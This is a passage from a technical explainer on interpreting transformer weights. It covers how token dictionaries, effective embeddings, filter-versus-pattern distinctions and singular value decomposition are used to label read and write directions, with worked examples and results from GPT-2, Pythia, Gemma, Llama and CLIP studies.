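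Analysts mostly use four dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Score of an entry | Where it fits best | If embeddings are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | e_t · v, with e_t a column of W_E | First layer | Same list as the unembedding, so "this token is here" and "this token comes next" look alike |
| Effective embeddings (tokens after the first MLP layer) | MLP₀(e_t) · v | Later components that respond to which token is at a position | Still differs from the unembedding |
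| Unembedding | row t of W_U, times v | Middle and late layers, where the stream holds predictions | May also work in early layers |
| Write directions of earlier components | u · v | Any layer after the first | Doesn't depend on tying |

The choice is easiest in the first attention layer. The residual stream there holds only the token's embedding and, in models such as GPT-2, a position embedding, so the raw embeddings are the right vectors to compare the input side with.

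Even there, a list may be full of spelling variants of one word, since token embeddings cluster by typography in both tied and untied models, according to *Kronecker Embeddings*. Vector length can also distort the ranking. In 1-billion-parameter OLMo models after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that nearly all the untied input embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. In the tied matrix, length rose with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell, so a ranking by dot product favors tokens of intermediate frequency. Cosines avoid this. They are also closer to what the first layer receives, because normalization divides out the length of the stream first.

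### Transpose or inverse

Dar and colleagues worked out how to express a read direction in terms of tokens. Let E be GPT-2's shared embedding matrix, with one column per token, and let E′ be a right inverse, so that EE′ is the identity. For any stream vector x,

x · v = (Eᵀx) · (E′v).

The vector Eᵀx contains the stream's token scores, which are the logit lens scores if one ignores normalization. If v is a read direction and E′ is an inverse of E, such as the pseudo-inverse, then E′v contains the weight that the component gives to each score. This suggests projecting read directions with E′ and write directions with Eᵀ. In practice, Dar and colleagues use Eᵀ for both.

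The two projections measure different things. Suppose "tea" has the vector (1, 0), "coffee" has (0.8, 0.6), and v is (1, 0). The transpose gives the component's response to each token's vector, which is 1 for "tea" and 0.8 for "coffee". The inverse gives the weight of each token's score in the component's reading. These weights are 1 for "tea" and 0 for "coffee", because the reading always equals the stream's "tea" score, whatever its "coffee" score is. If the stream contains only the vector for "coffee", its "tea" score is 0.8, so the reading is also 0.8.

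Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because people read only the top entries of a projection. They projected 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and compared the dot products computed from these shortened lists with the true ones. The cosine similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. When they kept many more entries, the pseudo-inverse did better. In GPT-2 Large, the pseudo-inverse did better at most list lengths but behaved erratically, and they still recommend the transpose because it is more predictable.

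They also give a simpler argument that treats the neuron as a detector. Showing it every token's vector and recording its responses amounts to multiplying v by Eᵀ. This argument supports using the *input* embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so the choice doesn't arise there, but in an untied model the analyst has to choose one.

One of their experiments shows that analyzing only the output side can miss interpretable changes from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the change in each weight vector onto the vocabulary. The changes often matched words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" in the matrices that read from the residual stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in), but not in those that write to it (W_O and W_out). A likely reason is that a new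 classifier had replaced the unembedding at the end of the model, so the write directions no longer had to align with words.

### The effective embedding

After the first layer, raw embeddings can be the wrong vectors to compare the input side with, even for a component that responds to a single token. Earlier circuit studies of GPT-2 Small had found that when a later component depends on which token is at a position, the output of the first MLP layer often matters more than the embedding itself. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of one attention head in that model, therefore replaces each token's embedding with an "effective embedding". This is computed by passing the token's embedding through the first MLP layer, with the first attention layer's output removed so that the result depends on that token alone, and keeping only what the MLP adds. In Pythia,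 the first attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the MLP's output already depends only on the token.

To justify stopping at the first MLP layer, they subtracted the raw embedding from the stream just after that layer had added its output. If later layers relied on the raw embedding, the loss should have risen sharply. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers as a whole can work without the raw embedding. An analyst who compares these layers' read directions with raw embeddings is using vectors that the layers don't need.

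Tied embeddings may explain part of this. In a tied model, a token's raw embedding scores highly as a prediction of the same token, but text seldom repeats a word immediately, so it helps to move the token's identity into other directions early on. Lopardo and colleagues found a related difference between tied and untied OLMo models. At the input, even a tuned lens missed the final predictions by about 9.2 bits in the tied model, compared with 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. But effective embeddings are also useful in untied models such as Pythia, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

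The subtraction shows that later layers don't need the raw embedding, but not that the effective embedding is enough, because the first attention layer's output and the position vectors stayed in the stream. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the effective embedding is enough for the head they were studying, in layer 10. They took the 5% of predictions on which the head helped most and, for each, the two tokens it attended to most. At each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the token's effective embedding. The head's attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09, and in a quarter of cases by 0.19 or more.

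A vector taken from later in the model worked better than the effective embedding. The researchers ran the model with attention limited to the current token and the start-of-text marker, and took the residual stream just before layer 10. With this "context-free" vector, the median drop was 0.06. Layers between the first and the tenth evidently keep changing how the model represents a token, even without context. For a late head, an analyst can build a dictionary of such vectors by running each vocabulary token through the model once, though the method then no longer uses the weights alone.

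### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used effective embeddings to find attention heads that move a token one step along a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". If a head attends only to token t, the raw OV circuit

W_U · OV · W_E

gives its direct effect on the logits, with one column per input token and one row per output token. Gould and colleagues replaced W_E to get the *effective* OV circuit:

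W_U · OV · MLP₀(W_E).

They then collected tokens from eight kinds of sequence: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the days and the months, abbreviations of both, and the letters of the alphabet. A head gets a token right if it raises the correct successor more than any other token in the same sequence. For "Monday", it has to raise "Tuesday" more than the other six days, but not more than every other word in the vocabulary. A head's successor score is the share of tokens it gets right, and a successor head scores above one half.

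Such heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model; GPT-2 Large has none. Where they occur, their scores stand out. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the best head scored eight times as high as the runner-up.

Because the circuit includes the first MLP layer, that layer might have been computing the successor. Gould and colleagues checked by applying a tuned lens straight after it in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. Fewer than 1% of the predictions were successors. The lens instead gave common continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". So the head computes the successor from the token representation that the MLP layer prepares.

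This also shows why the unembedding would be a poor dictionary for the head's input side. When it is applied directly to a token's effective embedding, it returns words that tend to follow that token. The effective embedding still encodes the token's identity, since a single learned linear map placed before the unembedding recovered the correct token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens not seen in training. Gould and colleagues conclude that the head reads from one set of directions and writes to another, and that the unembedding reads only the second.

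#### The mod-10 features

To find out what the head in Pythia-1.4B reads, they trained sparse autoencoders on the first MLP layer's outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of directions, here 512, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. For each number token, they removed one direction at a time from the rebuilt vector and recorded which removal most reduced the probability of the correct successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to depend on the same direction, with an average of 58.5% of each group sharing the group's most common one.

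Averaging over 100 training runs gave ten directions, f₀ to f₉, which Gould and colleagues call mod-10 features. When they passed f₃ through the head and the unembedding, the output favored numbers ending in 4, and the other features behaved the same way. Two methods that don't use an SAE gave similar results. The researchers trained a linear classifier on number tokens to predict the last digit. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.71 with the mod-10 features, and it gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens outside its training data, such as months and Roman numerals. They also identified the 16 neurons in the first MLP layer that mattered most for incrementing numbers. Many of these fired in a repeating pattern as the numbers went up, most commonly with a period of 10.

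Editing the features can also change the head's answer. Subtracting f₅ from the vector for "fifth" and adding f₇ makes the head favor "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head favors larger numbers over smaller ones regardless of the features. They also failed for days and letters. The head must therefore read something besides the mod-10 features.

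The raw circuit W_U · OV · W_E leaves out the layer that contains these periodic neurons. An analyst who used it would compare the head's read directions with vectors taken before those neurons act, and could miss the shared last-digit structure entirely. It is unclear how far the successor score would fall, because raw embeddings may already contain some information about number.

The token list also limits what the method can find. On ordinary text, successor behavior accounted for about 38% of the loss reduction that Gould and colleagues attributed to the head. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as by attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". The successor score couldn't detect this because it covers only tokens that have a successor. The score did predict the head's behavior on the tokens it covers. On all 64 numbered lists that the researchers tested, no other head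 did more to promote the correct next item.

### Splitting gate weights with the unembedding

By the middle layers, the residual stream contains partial predictions, and a neuron may respond to these as well as to the tokens in the text, so there is reason to use the unembedding as an input-side dictionary. Avrahamy and colleagues apply it to the gate weights of MLP neurons with ROTATE, which splits a weight vector into directions with high kurtosis. They chose the gate over the neuron's other read direction because the gate's activation is mostly positive, which makes the results easier to interpret.

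Simply projecting a gate vector w onto the vocabulary worked badly. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top 50 tokens as one group, hid them, took the next 50, and so on. In Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of these groups predicted the neuron's behavior less often than chance. ROTATE instead looks for directions close to w that have a sharper set of tokens:

1. Start from a random vector h and form the matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖². This is a reflection, which changes a vector's direction but not its length.
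2. Compute v = Rw and its token scores z = W_U v.
3. Adjust h to minimize −λ log(1 + kurtosis(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w), where the kurtosis of a bell curve counts as 0.
4. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens with extreme scores, and start again with a new h.

The kurtosis term rewards directions that act on few tokens. The cosine term keeps v close to w, since otherwise the search could settle on any direction with a clean token list, whether or not the neuron uses it. The constant λ balances the two terms, and hiding tokens stops the search from finding the same channel again. Avrahamy and colleagues repeat the search 50 times per vector. For one neuron in Gemma's layer 18, the top token is "until" for one gate channel and "negative" for another.

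They tested 100 neurons in each of two layers per model. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activate it most, then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel counted as faithful if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. For comparison, they took the SAE features most aligned with each gate vector, described them the same way, and also tried existing descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia.

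| Share of faithful channels or features | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE, same description method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SAE, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Avrahamy and colleagues considered the projection valid even in layer 4 of Gemma, because Gemma's unembedding is also its input embedding. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so they chose layers where the residual stream is closer to the unembedding. A sweep over more layers gives this reasoning some support. ROTATE's score stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 from layer 2 to layer 24 of Gemma, while in Llama it was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 and rose to 0.71 in layer 18. However, the models differ in many other ways, and even Llama's early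 layers scored well above chance.

The descriptions behind these scores used activating texts as well as the weights. The SAE descriptions produced in the same way also used activating texts, so ROTATE's lead over the SAE features is better evidence than its absolute scores.

A channel's top tokens also mostly differ from the tokens that the whole gate vector w responds to most. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked below the top 200 in the plain projection of w. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what random tokens would give. Evidence that a channel belongs to its neuron therefore has to come from behavior. In one such test, Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each activating text to the channel that had the largest dot product with the stream. Removing that channel from w brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different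 one left it almost unchanged. Some of this contrast comes from the assignment itself, which selects the channel whose removal is likely to change the activation most.

### What earlier components wrote

Everything in the residual stream except the embeddings comes from earlier components, so an analyst can also compare a read direction with their write directions. This works even for signals that don't correspond to any token, such as the output of the GPT-2 Medium neuron that steers an attention head toward the start of the text.

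McDougall and colleagues used this approach on the query side of their layer-10 head. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store ...", the head attends more to "John" than to "Mary". An attention score is linear in the query input, so they could split the difference between the two scores into one part for each earlier component. Two heads in layer 9 contributed the most. They then divided these heads' outputs into the part along the unembedding vector for "John" and the remainder, which contributed slightly more to the difference in attention. If they had compared the input only with unembedding vectors, they would have labeled it "John" and missed the larger part of the signal.

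However, the entries in this dictionary have no labels, so learning that a neuron reads from head 6 of layer 9 helps only if the analyst already knows what that head writes. The dictionary also grows with depth. Finally, a large dot product matters little if the earlier component is rarely active on the same text as the neuron.

### Filters and patterns

A read direction may not resemble the thing it detects, whichever dictionary it is compared with. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain imaging in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from data, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in the data. A good filter also has to cancel whatever overlaps with the signal, and some of its weights may serve only that purpose.

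Take a stream with two dimensions that contains a signal s and an unrelated disturbance n:

x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1).

s and n are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The first entry of x is s + n and the second is n, so the read direction (1, −1) recovers s exactly. The second entry contains no s, so the weight of −1 there only subtracts the noise. An analyst who interprets that weight as evidence about the signal would wrongly conclude that the component detects something negative in that dimension.

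The pattern can be recovered by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the input, which records how the entries vary together:

[[2, 1], [1, 1]] (1, −1) = (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues also divide by the variance of the component's reading, which is 1 here. The result is how much each entry of the stream tends to change when the reading rises by one unit.

Comparing both vectors with a small dictionary shows how each can mislead:

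| Dictionary entry | Dot product with the filter (1, −1) | Dot product with the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Disturbance, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Neither signal nor disturbance, (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The filter ranks the third entry as high as the signal, although neither the signal nor the disturbance points in that direction. The pattern gives the disturbance the same score as the signal, although the disturbance has no effect on the component's reading. Using cosines would score the disturbance lower than the signal, at 0.71. The filter shows what would change the component's reading, and the pattern shows what the stream usually looks like when the reading is high.

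Such filters are useful in transformers because token vectors overlap, so a component that detects one token may need a read direction that points partly away from others. A strange entry near the top of a read direction's list could be a by-product of this. Write directions don't have this problem, because whatever a component writes appears in the stream. The weights alone give the filter, but recovering the pattern it detects also requires the covariance of the stream at that layer, which depends on the text the analyst runs through the model.

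## Reading both sides at once with singular value decomposition

SVD splits an OV matrix into components that each pair a read direction v with a write direction u. Once an analyst has a token list for each direction, the two lists together form a rule: when the source token matches the list for v, the head promotes the tokens in the list for u.

The rule can fail even if both lists are accurate, because the model may not use the component as a unit. Most published tests cover only the write list.

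### Token lists from GPT-2

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture computed the SVD of weight matrices throughout the GPT-2 models. They multiplied the singular vectors that have the length of the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, then looked for a theme among each vector's top tokens. This method leaves no choice of side for the MLP matrices, because W_in has stream-length vectors only on its read side and W_out only on its write side. The vectors on the other side have one entry per neuron, so they can't be turned into token lists this way. OV has stream-length vectors on both sides, but Millidge and Black showed results only for the write side.

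Many of the lists had a clear topic. In layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one head had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had vectors for unrelated topics, including frost, rain and dogs, but each vector kept to one topic. In the later layers, Millidge and Black judged 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors highly interpretable. The first vector was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens at one end of its list and the least frequent at the other.

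As a control, they applied the same procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes, so the themes don't come from the unembedding matrix alone. But this control is weak because it doesn't compare the singular vectors with other directions in the same trained matrix. The result also contrasts with that of Belrose and colleagues, who used automatic scoring and found that most OV singular vectors scored no higher than random ones.

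Millidge and Black labeled the top 40 singular vectors of W_in in every layer of GPT-2 Medium by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They rejected vectors whose tokens had two clear themes, along with most doubtful cases. The share of interpretable vectors rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, vectors in the middle of the range were interpretable more often than the first vector or the weakest ones.

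They then had GPT-3 label the top 30 vectors of both MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, with a second prompt to check each label. The share with an accepted label typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. The hand labels showed the same trend with depth. But GPT-3 accepted about the same share at every rank, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency with the hand labels. They also warned that GPT-3 tended to invent themes, so the percentages are better treated as rough estimates.

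One difference between the two sides remains unexplained. In GPT-2 Medium, W_out had fewer readable vectors than W_in, and its readability peaked in the middle layers instead of continuing to rise. GPT-2 Large showed at most a weaker version of this pattern. If the vocabulary suited write directions better than read directions, W_out should have had more readable vectors than W_in.

Millidge and Black also tested some labels by editing the model. Subtracting σuvᵀ from a matrix removes one component and leaves the others intact. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a "fire" component from a head in layer 22 lowered that word's probability much more than removing other components did. Removing an "ice" component from the same head raised the probability of "fire". Such edits were rarely strong enough to change the model's overall behavior. The results support the labels on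 the write side, but they don't show what triggers a component, because each edit deletes the read and write directions together.

### Adding the read side

In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) examined both sides of OV in the smallest GPT-2 model, noting that the earlier work had considered only one. Layer 0 had no interpretable heads and layer 5 had one, but nine of the twelve heads in layer 11, the last layer, followed a pattern. Head 3 dealt with jobs and industries. One of its components reads "Dairy" and writes "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture), another reads "engine" and writes "drivers", and a third reads "trading" and writes "Sales". In head 11, the read and write lists were similar, so the head appears to copy what it reads. The write side alone couldn't have shown this, because a list of names looks the same whether the head copies names or produces them in response to something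 else.

Molina also passed 100 common nouns through each head's OV matrix and found the same themes in the results. This shows that the singular vectors summarize the matrix fairly, but it isn't independent evidence about the head's behavior on real text, since both results come from the same weights.

The read lists also have an ambiguity that the write lists lack. Because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, "Dairy" in a read list could mean either that the source token is "Dairy" or that the model predicts "Dairy" as the next token.

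In the last layer's QK matrices, the query-side singular vectors had the same themes as the OV matrices, such as punctuation in head 0 and gender in head 1, but the key-side vectors had no clear pattern. Two analysts who each inspected a different side would disagree about whether SVD makes these matrices readable.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so the dictionary can contain whole phrases. The paper takes its phrases from ConceptNet, a database with more than 1.3 million concepts. For each singular vector, the algorithm picks the closest phrase, then adds others that account for what is left of the vector and resemble the phrases already chosen. The weights on the phrases can't be negative.

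Gentile and colleagues mainly analyze the write side because it directly affects the final image representation. In the supplement, they also analyze the read side, where the phrases reproduced the vectors slightly less well. They suggest this is because read directions belong to the stream coming from the previous layer, which is further from the final space where they make the comparison.

The two sides of a component often had a common theme without naming the same thing:

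| Head in CLIP ViT-L/14 | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8 (colors) | orange | purple |
| | yellow | blue |
| Layer 23, head 0 (materials) | metal | leather |
| | glass | paper |
| Layer 22, head 2 (locations) | rooms in a house | outdoor places |
| | street | event rooms |

An analyst with only the right-hand column would probably call the first component a purple detector, although its read direction is closest to orange.

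Gentile and colleagues tested their labels on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier. A language model rated how strongly each component's phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of the high-scoring components to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of components at random lowered both figures slightly, to 72.0% and 45.1%. This is a much stronger test than checking whether a list looks coherent. However, the labels came from the write side, so the result doesn't show whether the read labels are correct.

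### Why each pair has two signs

Flipping the signs of both directions in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so the only meaningful sign information is which end of the read direction goes with which end of the write direction.

Suppose a component reads "Paris minus Berlin" and writes "French minus German". For Paris, the dot product is positive, so the component promotes French. For Berlin, it is negative, so the component subtracts French and adds German. To recover both rules, an analyst has to pair the top of the read list with the top of the write list, and the bottom with the bottom. Reversing both directions leaves the rules unchanged, but reversing only one, perhaps to put its tidier list at the top, would give the false rule that Paris promotes German.

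Molina chose the sign that brought the write direction closest to some token's embedding, then applied it to both sides. This keeps the read and write directions correctly paired but leaves out the component's other end. The phrase lists for CLIP also describe only one end of each vector, because their weights can't be negative. The component that reads orange and writes purple also responds to the opposite of orange by writing the opposite of purple.

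Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a vector usually had related themes and sometimes opposite ones, such as fire and ice. But if the residual stream only ever contains positive amounts of a feature, the head may never use the negative end of the matching read direction. A coherent list of tokens at that end would then describe something the head could do but doesn't.

### What happens when singular values are equal

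The identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, shows a more serious problem. In two dimensions, one decomposition has a component that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). But components that read and write (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), or any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors, are equally valid because all the singular values are 1. If the first dimension stands for tea and the second for coffee, the first decomposition gives the labels "tea" and "coffee", while the second gives "tea and coffee" and "tea minus coffee".

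Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. Compare these two matrices:

A = [[1.001, 0], [0, 0.999]]

B = [[1, 0.001], [0.001, 1]]

No entry of A differs from the corresponding entry of B by more than 0.001, and both matrices have the singular values 1.001 and 0.999. Yet the singular vectors of A lie along the two axes, and those of B lie at 45° to them. A few more training steps could change the weights by this much and so replace every label.

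A reader of Millidge and Black's study raised this objection because nearly all the singular values in their plot for one OV matrix seemed to be about 10 or about 0, which would make the individual vectors close to arbitrary. Another reader suspected that the plot's scale hid real differences. Millidge and Black's revised text describes a roughly exponential decline over the 64 nonzero values, with a faster drop at the start. This only partly answers the objection, because neighboring values can still be close. If 64 values fell tenfold at a steady exponential rate, each would be only about 4% smaller than the one before.

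The subspace spanned by a group of near-equal components is much more stable than the individual vectors. So is the mapping from inputs to outputs within the group, since any valid decomposition of the identity still pairs each read direction with the same write direction. Claims about a whole head are therefore safer than claims about one vector. If every direction a head writes relates to industries, any mixture of them will also look related to industries. The GPT-2 head with separate vectors for frost, rain and dogs is harder to explain as an arbitrary mixture, because mixing would have blurred the topics.

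To check whether each singular vector can be interpreted on its own, an analyst can plot the singular values, then add a little noise to the matrix and recompute the SVD. Vectors that rotate into one another need to be described together.

### How orthogonality mixes separate mechanisms

When the singular values are well separated, SVD gives a unique set of perpendicular directions. These can still be the wrong directions for the analyst's purpose, because the model's own mechanisms need not be perpendicular.

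Let a matrix contain two mechanisms of equal strength. The first reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0). The second reads (0.8, 0.6) and writes (0, 1). Their write directions are perpendicular, but their read directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.8. Adding the two rank-one pieces gives

W = [[1, 0], [0.8, 0.6]].

To find the write singular vectors, multiply W by its transpose:

WWᵀ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

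The eigenvectors of this matrix are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. The singular values are the square roots, 1.34 and 0.45.

| | Reads | Writes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Mechanism 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| SVD component 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.34 |
| SVD component 2 | (0.32, −0.95) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.45 |

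Both write singular vectors are equal mixtures of the two true write directions. The first component reads what the mechanisms' inputs have in common and writes both outputs. The second reads the difference between the inputs and writes the difference between the outputs. If the mechanisms were "tea promotes cup" and "coffee promotes mug", an analyst would find a strong component for hot drinks and a weak one that contrasts tea with coffee. These two components add up to exactly the same W as the two original rules, so an analyst can't tell from the weights alone that the model learned two separate rules.

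The mixing on the write side also comes entirely from the overlap on the read side. SVD fails to recover the true write directions even though they are perpendicular, and an analyst who knew only that they were perpendicular might expect it to succeed.

When the mechanisms have unequal strengths, the decomposition recovers the stronger one more accurately, but not the weaker one. If mechanism 1 is three times as strong, the first component's write and read directions have cosines of 0.96 and nearly 1 with mechanism 1's. The second component's read direction must be perpendicular to the first's, so it comes out near (−0.05, 1.00), which has a cosine of only 0.56 with mechanism 2's read direction, (0.8, 0.6). Its write direction still has a cosine of 0.96 with mechanism 2's, so the second component's input label would be badly off even though its output label would be about right.

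### When singular vectors match features

None of this would matter much if the features a head uses were perpendicular. Franco and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that training pushes a QK matrix and the features it reads toward this arrangement.

Their toy model packs 20 features into 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, training spreads the features evenly, in ten pairs that point in opposite directions. When the model also has to attend based on one query feature and one key feature, those two become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, in order of importance. During training, the singular vectors seemed to shift first, and the features then aligned with them.

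Franco and colleagues also derived what a trained head should converge to when the features are fixed and only one pair matters. If x is the query feature and y the key feature, the QK matrix is proportional to

(Σ_X⁻¹ x)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y)ᵀ.

Here Σ_X is the sum of ffᵀ over all query features f, and Σ_Y is the same sum for key features. When the features spread evenly in all directions, both sums are multiples of the identity, so the singular vectors point exactly along x and y, and they stay close to those directions when the spread is nearly even.

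Otherwise the singular vectors are filters in Haufe and colleagues' sense. Suppose the query features are the signal (1, 0) and the disturbance (1, 1) from the earlier example, and the head should respond only to the signal. The formula gives a query-side singular vector along (1, −1), at 45° to the feature it detects. A perfectly trained head would have this singular vector, but an analyst who took it for the feature itself would be wrong.

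The toy model also shows where alignment fails. When a five-dimensional head had more than five pairs to detect, the strongest pairs mostly kept a singular vector each, while the weakest all shared the last one. Alignment also failed when features were rare. With four pairs to detect, all four aligned when each feature had a 7% chance of appearing in a token, but only two aligned at 4% and one at 2%. Franco and colleagues explain that the two features in such a pair occur together too rarely for the head to learn the pair. Many features of natural language are rarer than this, though real models also train on far more text.

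In real language models nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features match singular vectors, then only a few terms in the SVD expansion of the QK score should account for the attention. In their test sentence, Simon and Andrew are working at a restaurant and Simon gives a basketball to someone, whom the model should name as "Andrew". For 12 heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to this task, they split the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens into these terms.

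By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full difference. This count can make attention look simpler than it is, because the terms can have opposite signs. If the terms are 5, 4, −6 and −2, they add up to 1, so the first term alone exceeds the total even though all four matter. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on the terms' absolute sizes, which doesn't have this flaw, and it also showed a few terms coming to dominate during training.

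Franco and colleagues' best evidence is a control that Millidge and Black's study lacked. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, the concentration disappeared. The singular vectors therefore differ from arbitrary directions in a way the head's limited rank can't explain. The control can't establish the order of singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal, or what any of the directions mean. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that in real models some singular vectors may reflect a direction that many features share, rather than a particular feature.

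The largest terms often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. A singular value gives a component's strength for an input along its read directions, but actual inputs may contain much more of some directions than others. Reading only the top few singular vectors can therefore miss the ones a head relies on.

### Singular directions within heads and MLPs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used training to choose the directions. They added the biases to each matrix as an extra input or output, then computed the SVD of every head's QK and OV matrices and of both MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. They gave each singular component a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 left the component unchanged. A value of 0 removed a QK component, but for an OV or MLP component it replaced the activity with that from a similar prompt with a different answer. They then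 trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while using as few components as possible.

| Task | Components pruned | KL divergence from original | Accuracy, pruned / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, as in "Mary gave a raspberry to" | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Predicting a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

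KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is 0 when the two are identical. The pronoun result is impressive because about 3% of the components nearly preserve the accuracy. On the number task, the paper describes the impact as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned selection of components preserved the predictions much better than the largest components or random ones did. This would be better evidence for SVD in particular if the same training did worse in a randomly rotated basis, because a flexible mask may find a small set of components that preserves the predictions in many bases.

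They also examined the directions within head 6 of layer 9, which helps copy the correct name into the answer. The first singular direction responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to any later one. The seventh separated names from action words such as "went" and "gave", with average activations of about +3.5 and −4.4 respectively. The 28th, which an analysis of only the top ten directions would have missed, also responded to names, sometimes more strongly at the first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 at first and 2.1 when it appeared again.

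These activations describe only what triggers a direction. To test how directions affect the model's output, Ahmad and colleagues intervened on ones that favor "he" or "she". Changing only the strength of such a direction flipped the predicted pronoun every time. They caution that they analyzed each matrix separately, although behavior may depend on interactions between components. They also caution that singular directions aren't guaranteed to be the model's own units. Their masks can turn a singular vector up or down but can't rotate it, so they can't separate two mechanisms that are mixed as in the example above.

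In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026, ICML), Xue and Andrzejak extend the paired reading to MLPs. They call each rank-one component of an MLP matrix a detector–effector unit. One singular vector detects a pattern in the input, and the strength of the match determines how much of the other singular vector the matrix writes to its output. They also measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. In tests on GPT-2 models, their method identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as sparse autoencoders.

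The terms suit a single matrix well, but an MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. A component of W_in detects a direction in the residual stream and produces a pattern across neurons, while a component of W_out detects a pattern across neurons and writes to the residual stream. Unlike a component of OV, neither describes a complete map from the residual stream back to itself.

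The nonlinearity can also give the two signs of a component unrelated effects. Suppose a component of W_in drives two ReLU neurons in opposite directions, with the pattern (1, −1). After the ReLU, a positive input gives (1, 0) and a negative input gives (0, 1), so each sign activates a different neuron. The two neurons can have entirely different write directions, in which case no single write vector describes both outputs. In OV, reversing the sign of an input along a read direction always reverses the sign of the output.

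### A test that every matrix passed

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) divide each matrix's input dimensions into blocks, usually 128 to 512 wide, and compute a separate SVD for each block. Each component consists of a trigger, a write and a strength. They evaluated seven matrices in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and all 182 passed.

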